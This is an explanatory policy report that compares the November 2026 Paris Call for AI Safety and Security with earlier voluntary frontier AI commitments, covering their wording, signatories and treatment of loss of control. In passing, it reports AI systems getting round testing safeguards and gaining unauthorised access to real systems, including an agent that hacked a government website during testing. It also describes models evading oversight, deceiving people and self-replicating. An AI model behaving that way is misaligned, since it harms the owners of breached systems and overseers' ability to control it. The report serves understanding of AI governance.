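# The Paris Call of November 2026 compared with earlier voluntary frontier AI commitments

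## What did AI companies and governments promise before November 2026?

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a voluntary declaration on the most capable AI models. (It is separate from the 2018 declaration on security in cyberspace that is also called the Paris Call.) By then, companies and governments had been making promises about advanced AI for more than three years. Starting in July 2023, leading AI companies made commitments to the Biden administration (the White House commitments). In May 2024, an overlapping group of companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul (the Seoul commitments). In February 2025, governments signed a statement at the AI Action Summit in Paris (the 2025 Paris declaration).

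Of these three, the Paris Call acknowledges only the Seoul commitments. The preamble in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the version from the French president's office, lists them among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation. The others are the G7's Hiroshima process, a G7 meeting on AI at Evian, a United Nations Security Council meeting of 23 September and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The White House commitments and the 2025 Paris declaration are still worth comparing with the Call, because the Seoul signatories adopted the White House promises almost item by item, and the 2025 declaration came out of a summit that France hosted 21 months before the Call.

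### Frontier models and voluntary commitments

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering questions about chemistry and analysing images. Governments single these models out because a dangerous ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, is likely to appear first in the most capable models. Which models qualify changes over time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in July 2023 but is long out of date now. A pledge about frontier models therefore has to define which models it covers, and the earlier texts did this in different ways.

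A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires the signatory to make. A company that breaks one may embarrass itself, but no regulator can fine it for that alone.

Governments asked for such promises because they had few alternatives. By mid-2023 the United States Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), written by the law firm DWT for its clients, explained that binding rules, whether by executive order, regulation or statute, would take time and that, meanwhile, the commitments gave "some measure of accountability" and a possible framework for later government action. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the full commitments, also described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

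Outside observers mostly accepted that voluntary commitments would come first, and worried about whether binding rules would follow. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments were a valuable first step but had to lead to binding regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, was more critical, objecting in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the government had announced no way to enforce them.

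National laws also apply mainly within national borders, while developers sell their models nearly everywhere. The Biden administration consulted twenty other governments on its commitments, including France, India, Japan and the United Kingdom. Voluntary pledges can cover companies in different countries more easily than laws can, and the hosts in Seoul used this a year later to recruit companies from China and the Gulf.

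### The White House commitments

President Biden brought seven companies to the White House on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A copy of that day's fact sheet, with a plain-language version of the promises, is in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), part of a public collection of AI laws and policies. The full text has eight promises under three principles. The first two come under safety, the next two under security and the last four under trust. The companies undertook to:

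1. red-team their models, meaning that staff and outside experts deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. The companies were to pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattack, the use of tools and physical systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias;
2. share information with one another and with governments about safety risks, dangerous or unexpected capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, through a forum that they would found or join;
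3. protect unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model, against intruders and against their own insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses, with bounties, contests or prizes;
5. build watermarks or records of origin into AI-generated audio and images, so that users can recognise them;
6. publish a report with each significant new public release, covering the model's capabilities, its limitations, the uses it suits and the results of safety tests;
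7. give priority to research on societal risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy;
8. develop frontier systems that help with large problems such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats.

These promises differ considerably in how firmly they bind companies. An outsider can check whether a company runs a bounty programme or has published a report with a new model. It is much harder to say what would count as breaking the eighth promise or the seventh, under which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams".

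Promises about particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The commitments list GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so these promises did not cover the models the companies were already selling. On the most natural reading, "current" means July 2023, so the threshold is fixed, and more models would have passed it as they improved.

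Companies promised red-teaming and public reports only for major public releases. A company that trained a powerful model and used it only internally did not have to provide either, though it still had to protect the model's weights.

The text contains no deadlines. The companies intended their commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but nobody specified whose regulations, or who would decide whether the issues were substantially the same.

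Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the pledges as "an important bridge to government action". The eight promises had the same headings as in July, but the newcomers signed a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). It covers models more powerful than any the signing company has produced, while the July text covered models beyond the whole industry's frontier. The change suited the new group because companies like Adobe or Salesforce might never have built a general model stronger than GPT-4, and the July wording would then have required almost nothing of them.

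The September text also loosened some of the language. It said red-teaming should be done "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". The list of dangers to test for now applied only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A new sentence in the introduction recognised that companies' responsibilities differ depending on their role in making or supplying an AI system.

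Apple became the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) says that the president's executive order on AI, issued nine months earlier, had built on the companies' commitments. The order directed federal agencies to work on testing guidelines and risk frameworks, but it fell short of the legislation that the administration had said it would pursue.

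### From Washington to Seoul

Two international efforts took place alongside the American one. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, produced a code of conduct for AI developers through the Hiroshima process, which Japan led. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a summit at Bletchley Park in England (Total Telecom, *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

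Six months after Bletchley, the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea held the follow-up summit in Seoul and online. On the opening day, 21 May 2024, they announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and xAI from the United States.

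Governments also issued two documents in Seoul, but these are separate from the Seoul commitments, which only companies made. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted a declaration on international cooperation, reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). Ministers followed with a statement the next day, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

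### The Seoul commitments

The UK government, a host of the summit, wrote in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that the Seoul commitments built on the American ones and on the Hiroshima code. Near the beginning of the full text, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies affirm eight "current best practices". These are the eight White House promises, from red-teaming to helping address the world's greatest challenges, shortened from more than two pages to one paragraph.

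The new matter lies in the rest of the document, which has three outcomes and, beneath them, eight commitments with Roman numerals. Five of the eight fall under the first outcome, that companies effectively identify, assess and manage risks. They make up a procedure:

- **I.** Assess the risks of a frontier model across its whole life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
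- **II.** Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and monitor how close a model comes.
- **III.** Explain which safeguards will keep the risks within those thresholds.
- **IV.** Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, where no safeguard suffices, the company will not develop or deploy the model at all.
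- **V.** Keep investing in the ability to do all this, and take account of emerging standards and science.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Under I, the company tests for that ability. Under II, it has written down in advance that the ability is intolerable without safeguards, and why. Under III, it describes the safeguards, which might be filters on the model's answers and tighter security for its weights. Under IV, it has a procedure to follow if a test finds the ability.

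The second outcome, accountability, contains only commitment VI, in which companies promise to set up internal governance for the first five commitments, with clear roles and enough resources. The third outcome is transparency. In VII, companies promise to publish how they are carrying out the other commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They are to share what they cannot publish with trusted parties, such as their home governments. In VIII, they promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models, so a company that involved no outsiders could meet this commitment by saying so.

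Each company promised to show how it had met the commitments by publishing a safety framework, which explains how it assesses severe risks and what it does about them, by the next summit, in France. That summit opened on 10 February 2025, so the companies had a little under nine months. This is the only deadline for companies in the three earlier texts that an outsider could check.

Several companies had been publishing such frameworks on their own initiative since September 2023, before sixteen promised to do so at Seoul, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models. In the British announcement, OpenAI's Anna Makanju pointed to her company's Preparedness Framework, adopted the year before.

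The White House text lists dangers for which every company should test, whereas in Seoul the companies agreed on the parts that a framework must have and left the content to each of them. A company picks its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate", and decides whether a model has reached them. It may change its approach if it does so openly and gives its reasons. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, expected the commitments to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough". That seems to be how they were meant to work. Nobody had the power to reject a weak framework, but publication would expose it to criticism.

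The Seoul commitments apply to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so the threshold rises as the best models improve. A model released in 2026 that is far stronger than GPT-4 but well behind the year's best falls within the July 2023 White House definition, yet outside a strict reading of the Seoul one. A Seoul signatory that had fallen behind the leaders could therefore argue that it had no frontier model to assess. The Seoul commitments also cover training, whereas the White House promises on testing and reporting apply only when a model is publicly released. The Seoul text has no expiry date and no clause ending the commitments once laws are in place.

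Four more companies signed just before the deadline. The page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an addition of signatories on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, identified them as Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. Zhipu.ai had until then been the only Chinese company on the list. With twenty companies in Seoul and sixteen in Washington, the two groups overlap by ten:

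| Companies | White House commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability | Yes | No |
| 01.ai, G42, Magic, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai | No | Yes |

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul commitments in the UK government's announcement and added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

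### The 2025 Paris declaration

France and India co-chaired the next summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its name had changed from AI Safety Summit, used at Bletchley, to AI Action Summit, and its agenda had widened. The closing text, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has six numbered paragraphs and, according to a footnote, concerns only civil uses of AI.

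The signatories affirmed six priorities: widening access to AI to reduce digital divides; making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"; helping innovation thrive while avoiding market concentration; steering AI towards good effects on work and labour markets; making AI sustainable for people and the planet; and coordinating international governance. Nine countries also founded a platform and incubator for public-interest AI. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

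The declaration mentions safety in its second priority, as one of seven adjectives, and in a short paragraph near the end. In that paragraph, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". In diplomatic usage, "note" is about the weakest verb available; "welcome" or "endorse" would have expressed some support. The companies' frameworks were due at this summit, but the declaration does not assess them or list the companies that had published one. It also does not use the word "frontier", define the models in question, set duties for developers or give any deadline.

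This limits what a comparison can show. Governments signed the declaration, and they can't be faulted for not promising to red-team models they do not build. The declaration is evidence of which subjects governments thought worth putting in a joint statement at the start of 2025, and the two company texts are evidence of what developers were willing to promise. The declaration is weak even as a promise by governments. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that member states' delegations voted unanimously to endorse it as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument.

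Reports differ on how many countries signed. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) gives 58, while AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) gives 61, citing the French presidency. Part of the confusion comes from the first official list, which had 73 entries but included Estonia twice and omitted Cambodia. That list also included international bodies such as the United Nations and the OECD, and a few private organisations, among them Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, but no leading frontier developer. A later list from the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, and no private organisations.

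The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, which drew more attention than any of the signatures. Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* reported that the British government invoked the "national interest". HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported a British spokesperson's complaint that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance. AL24 News attributed both refusals to concerns about national interests and regulation. These two governments had done the most to obtain the earlier pledges, the United States in Washington and the United Kingdom at Bletchley and Seoul, although the US administration had changed three weeks before the summit. Eleven of the twenty Seoul signatories have their headquarters in the United States. The other nine are based in Canada, China, France, Korea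 and the United Arab Emirates, all of which signed the declaration.

### New Delhi, February 2026

Companies and governments made another round of promises in February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary undertakings endorsed by leading frontier companies and Indian firms. Under the first, companies are to turn data on how people use AI in practice into evidence for policymakers, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. This has little to do with severe risks, despite the word "frontier" in the commitments' name. Governments adopted a separate, non-binding declaration, and this time every member of the G7 signed, including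 the United States and the United Kingdom.

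## What does the Paris Call say, and who signed it?

The Paris Call followed two other diplomatic efforts. France chaired the G7 in 2026 and hosted the group's AI meeting at Evian. Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026), an article on a French technology and media site, describes the November gathering at the Élysée as a continuation of that G7 work. But several of the Call's themes had also appeared in an appeal that Finland and Norway launched in September. France did not sign that appeal at its launch.

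### The September call

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published the appeal on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered at the United Nations in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is less than a page long. The signatories write that AI must remain "under human direction, oversight and control", and that capable AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. That same week, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had hacked an Australian government website during testing, according to Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle* (2026).

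Stubb and Støre gave their reasons in the Finnish president's press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Stubb argued that countries should cooperate on AI rather than compete or withdraw. Støre wanted the most advanced models to develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them. According to the release, the heads of the largest American AI companies had also been warning in the preceding weeks about where their companies' work was heading.

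The leaders made three requests:

- Companies should draw up transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment, and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
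- Members of the United Nations should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

Verification means that someone other than the party that made a promise can check whether it has been kept. None of the three earlier texts provides for verification.

At launch the call had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. The next day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the number of countries as 21. Another country may have joined overnight, or the count of 21 may include Finland twice, since its president and its prime minister both signed.

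France's absence attracted attention at home. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, published on 23 September, noted that India, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and China had not signed either, and cautioned that a government can leave a text unsigned without opposing its principle. The French minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, had not commented. France is not on the list that the Finnish president's office published on 21 September, but it may have joined later, since the call stayed open to other leaders. By November France was willing to cite the earlier call with approval, as the preamble of the Paris Call mentions it by name.

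### From New York to the Élysée

The United Nations Security Council, of which France is a permanent member, met to discuss AI on 23 September, two days after the launch. Puel (2026), in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle*, an article built around the French foreign minister's account, describes the latest events there as unprecedented, although the Council had first debated AI in July 2023.

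In a separate US arrangement, leading AI and technology companies signed an accord at the White House at the end of September to police their own development. Euronews called the accord "moral" and linked it to growing worldwide pressure from citizens and elected officials for rules on the industry.

President Emmanuel Macron held his own meeting on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on global problems. About 50 people took part, some in Paris and some online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. They included heads of government, researchers and the leaders of major AI companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the participants.

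Macron wrote afterwards that everyone had made commitments on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. If he meant the Call, "everyone" was an exaggeration, because the United States took part in the meeting but did not sign it.

### What happened to the September requests

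The Paris Call includes most of the September call's requests to governments. It provides for common technical standards and for sharing information about serious incidents, and mentions making evaluation methods more accessible "to countries across different regions".

The request to companies was much weaker in November than in September. In September the leaders wanted mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for evaluators to do their work. In November the developers promised to support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The November text omits the words "mandatory" and "pre-deployment" and any reference to how much access evaluators should get.

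The Paris Call does not include the proposed UN institution. The closest equivalent is a line in which signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents. The Call also sets no capability thresholds that would bring states together. It names loss of control as a risk but does not repeat the September sentence that AI must remain under human control.

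The two calls most likely differ because of who signed them. In the September call, political leaders asked others to act, so they could ask for mandatory testing without having to carry it out themselves. Companies including OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, so it could contain only what they were prepared to accept. Of the four texts compared here, the Paris Call is the only one in which governments and leading developers make promises to each other.

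### Reading the verbs

The Call opens with a preamble, followed by three "major strategic commitments". In the preamble, the signatories agree that a "clear, understandable, and predictable" regulatory framework is needed, that quick results are urgent in areas such as transparency and incident reporting, and that rigorous evaluation standards are necessary. The AI companies' support for regulation is notable, though a company would also use those three adjectives to describe the kind of regulation it prefers.

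The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text of the commitments. How much a signatory has promised usually depends on the main verb. A signatory that "commits" or "agrees" to do something has promised to do it, while one that "affirms" a principle has declared support for it. "Recognize" and "acknowledge" are weaker still, because a company can acknowledge a risk and do nothing about it without breaking its word.

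Some clauses of the Paris Call apply to all signatories, whom the text groups as policy makers, researchers and developers. Others apply only to policy makers or only to developers of frontier models, but none apply only to researchers.

### A common framework for evaluation

All three groups are "committed to establishing a common framework" for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. This wording is firm, but the text describes the framework mostly in conditional terms, saying that common standards, evaluation tools and methods "would" support it. These would focus on two kinds of danger. The first is misuse, especially for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second is the risk from models that act with growing autonomy or are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers or users did not intend. The second kind includes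 loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

The signatories also commit to closer technical cooperation. They "recognize" that existing bodies can help make test results comparable, and name the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes that test AI.

In the most concrete promise in this part, signatories "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations" in a standard format and to create a shared repository open to the public. The repository "could" hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. Technomedia says outsiders have trouble comparing results from the companies that signed at Seoul because those companies chose their own thresholds. With a common format, it says, a public authority could compare laboratories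 and follow a risk from one version of a model to the next.

How useful it is will depend on details the signatories left open. They didn't define "sensitive", so each developer will presumably decide what to hold back. They also didn't say who will run the repository or when it will open. "Our evaluations" could mean tests that companies run on their own models, tests by government institutes, or both.

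### Responsibility and accountability

In the part on accountability, all signatories first affirm the principle that everyone in the AI ecosystem is responsible according to their role. They then "commit to ensure strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This is the strongest wording in the Call, but its effect depends on which standards exist in each country.

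Policy makers then "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. The stated reasons are to protect the people affected and to provide companies with "legal certainty for their economic development". No government promises to pass such a law, and the text does not specify whether developers should bear more liability or less.

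Developers of frontier models have the longest list:

- They **commit** to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. There is no condition attached, but also no indication of when they must disclose or to whom.
- They **commit** to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, with several qualifications, and to put in place mechanisms for shutting down models within their control.
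- They **acknowledge** the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards. One method is "abliteration", which means altering a model's parameters so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Developers also acknowledge the importance of dealing with this while keeping the benefits of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.
- They **recognize the importance** of internal governance that includes continuous risk management, monitoring of new capabilities in real time, rigorous red-teaming, and reporting lines that protect the company's own researchers.
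- They are **committed to working on** clear internal governance, in which staff have set responsibilities and enough resources, and somebody independent oversees the work.

In the sentence on internal governance, developers "recognize the importance that internal governance must mandate" these practices. The main verb is "recognize", so the sentence doesn't oblige anyone to do anything, despite the words "must mandate".

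The promise to work on a governance structure is firmer, but in one respect it is a step back from Seoul. Five of the Paris companies promised there to set up such governance, and two and a half years later they promised only to work on it. The Paris promise adds independent oversight.

The Call also leaves unclear how many signatories these clauses cover. They apply to "developers of frontier models", but the Call never defines a frontier model. Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters, and Hugging Face, which is best known for hosting other people's models, could reasonably conclude that the clauses don't apply to them. The clauses plainly cover OpenAI and Anthropic, and Microsoft and Mistral AI would find it hard to argue that they aren't covered too.

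### Sharing information about incidents

All three groups are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". "Committed" is a strong word, but the promise is so general that it would be hard to show that a signatory had broken it. The text then describes rapid alert systems as "essential", but no one commits to building one.

After that, the wording is weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements so that companies and governments classify incidents in the same way and quickly share information about the serious ones. They single out cyber incidents, "AI control incidents", and early signs of serious harm. The information could pass between companies, between governments, or between companies and governments. The signatories do not call for a new mechanism for cooperation, and only see value in exploring whether one would help.

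This part ends with a promise by policy makers alone. They "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" through which whistleblowers, including company employees, can raise concerns about systemic risks. People with reasonable grounds should be able to use these channels without fear of legal or professional retaliation. This is the only place in the Call where governments "commit" to anything on their own. It is one of the easier promises to check, since a government either offers such a channel or does not. The Call sets no deadline for this or anything else, whereas the Seoul companies had to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit.

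### The published versions

At least three governments published the text, under different titles. The Élysée, the French president's office, posted it in English as the Paris Call and in French as *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), where *sécurité* covers both "safety" and "security". The Dutch government calls it the Paris Declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada published it as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

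The most interesting difference in wording is in the preamble. In the Élysée and Dutch versions, the signatories want urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", but the Canadian version omits verification. The Canadian page is time-stamped 13:40 in Ottawa, about an hour before the Élysée posted its two pages. It may therefore contain a slightly older draft, although the Canadian government updated the page that evening and the word is still missing.

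The word "verification" has little practical effect, because it appears only in this list of things the signatories consider urgent and in none of the three commitments. A government that wanted to press for international checks could cite it as evidence that the signatories had accepted the idea, but not that they had agreed to do anything about it.

### Who signed

The versions disagree more seriously about the signatories:

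| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November | Élysée list on 10 November, as reported by Technomedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 6: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | 9: the same six, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom | 12, including Canada, France and Kenya, but not Japan or the United Kingdom |
| Companies | 10: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, with Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia | 9: the same without Sakana AI | 10 |
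| Civil society | 4: AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI | None listed | 7, including LawZero |

Some of these differences arose because the list grew. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's page, the statement was open to new endorsements and its list was still changing. Technomedia's count of twelve states, ten companies and seven civil society organisations is the highest and probably the latest. The Dutch government most likely left out Sakana AI, a Japanese company, by mistake, since Stanciuc also includes it and Technomedia's total of ten companies is high enough to include it.

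Sources disagree on whether Japan and the United Kingdom signed. The Government of the Netherlands names both among the governments that signed on 9 November, but according to Technomedia, both took part in the meeting and are absent from the Élysée's list. Growth in the number of signatories cannot explain the difference, because the two countries would have had to join and then drop out within a day. Dutch officials may have worked from a list of participants or expected signatories, or the Élysée may have been slow to add two names. France, as host, keeps the list, which favours Technomedia's account, but the Dutch list is an official publication by a government that signed. Only the six states on the Canadian list are beyond doubt as signatories.

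Britain's signature would mean the most, because the country refused to sign the 2025 Paris declaration. Besides its complaint about global governance, the British government said at the time that the declaration did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", as HRD reported. The Paris Call covers much of what was missing, with provisions on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and has little of the 2025 material on jobs, energy and digital divides, so a British change of mind would be easy to understand. The government also wants to take international AI standards to the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). This shows interest in the subject but does not establish whether Britain signed.

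All six states on the first list except France had also signed the September call. The other fifteen countries that launched the September call, including Germany, Spain, Denmark and Australia, were not on the first list in November, and neither was the European Commission. Kenya has since joined, according to Technomedia. Even with twelve states, the Call has far fewer than the 58 countries that signed the 2025 Paris declaration, though that declaration committed them to much less.

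Five of the companies had already signed the Seoul commitments: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other five had signed neither the Seoul nor the White House commitments, and most are much smaller than OpenAI or Microsoft. These five are Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models; Domyn, from Italy; Hugging Face; Sakana AI; and Synthesia, from London.

The civil society signatories include groups that work directly on the safety of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, who had called for regulation when the Seoul commitments came out, signed for LawZero, his research organisation. SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, and the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri) also signed.

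### Who did not sign

The United States and China are missing from all the lists, as are Google, Meta and xAI. So is Amazon, which had signed both the White House and Seoul commitments. Of the seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023, only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in Paris. Fifteen of the twenty Seoul signatories are absent, including every company from China, Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

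Technomedia reports that Google, Meta and xAI did not sign but gives no reason, and the pattern of signatures does not suggest an obvious one. Three of the largest American companies signed although their government did not, so they were evidently free to do so. The US government joined the New Delhi declaration in February, so it does not refuse every international text on AI. It sent a senior minister to the Paris discussions, and it had concluded its own accord with companies less than six weeks earlier. It may have seen no need for another one under French leadership, but this is a guess.

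China did not sign the Paris Call. It had signed the 2025 Paris declaration, but that text contained almost nothing on the control of frontier models. China did not sign the September call at its launch either.

Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI have not signed the Paris Call, though any of them still could. They still have their Seoul commitments, but the Paris Call's new commitments don't apply to them, including the promise to be able to shut down a model during training or internal use.

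## Is loss of control a new subject for such a pledge?

The idea of loss of control is older than the Paris Call, although none of the three earlier texts compared here contains the phrase. Companies promised in 2023 to test for one ability that could lead to loss of control. Governments described the risk at Bletchley and again at Seoul, then left it out of the 2025 Paris declaration.

### The wording from 2023 to 2025

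Under the White House commitments, companies agreed to red-team for several dangers, including "the capacity for models to make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'". A model that can install itself on other computers could be harder to stop, because a copy might keep running after the developer has switched off the original. Evaluators can test for this ability by giving a model access to a sealed network and seeing whether it sets up a working copy. The companies did not discuss why a model might copy itself, and did not promise any particular response if a test found that it could. The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct repeated the item in October 2023 and added the risk of models training other models.

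The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 went further, stating that substantial risks may come from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second of these is misalignment. The Paris Call likewise pairs misuse by people with failures of control. The declaration's signatories included the United States, China, the United Kingdom and France, but they only recognised the risk, and no company signed.

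At Seoul in May 2024, companies and ministers described the danger in separate documents. The companies promised to set thresholds for "severe risks" but did not list those risks. A company could therefore write a safety framework about biological weapons and cyberattacks, leave out loss of control, and still meet the commitment. Some companies covered the subject anyway; OpenAI's 2023 framework, for instance, included "model autonomy" as a risk category.

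The ministers were much more specific the next day. They wrote that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Their examples were getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, and "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human permission. Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has the chance. A developer has to know about both, since a model that could escape supervision but never tries is much less worrying than one that tries whenever a task gets difficult. The ministers also acknowledged the need to prevent "misuse or misalignment" of models that act on their own. Their statement describes the risk more fully than the Paris Call does.

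The 2025 Paris declaration does not mention loss of control, misalignment or models that act autonomously. In the paragraph on safety, the only risk governments name is to "information integrity", meaning the risk of false or misleading content.

Loss of control came up again in September 2026, first in the Finnish and Norwegian appeal and two days later at the United Nations Security Council. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI telling the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments for common standards on testing, loss of control and misuse, similar to what the Paris Call proposed less than seven weeks later. The American representative, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or build new structures of global governance.

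### What the phrase in the Call means

The Call uses the words "loss of control" only once, in its passage on common technical standards. In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, that passage mentions both misuse and "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control".

The phrase gives two causes, autonomy and misalignment, and one example of the harm they may cause. Autonomy is growing because companies let models work for hours or days without a person approving each step. This saves labour but leaves people fewer chances to notice that a model has gone wrong. Misalignment can arise in training. If developers reward a model for completing tasks, it may learn to complete them in ways the developers would have forbidden had they thought of them.

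Because the signatories wrote "or", either cause is enough. A well-aligned model can still misinterpret its situation and do damage before anyone steps in. A misaligned model that only answers questions can do less harm, because a person has to act on what it writes. The danger is greatest when both causes are present, because a misaligned model then has the time and means to pursue its aims.

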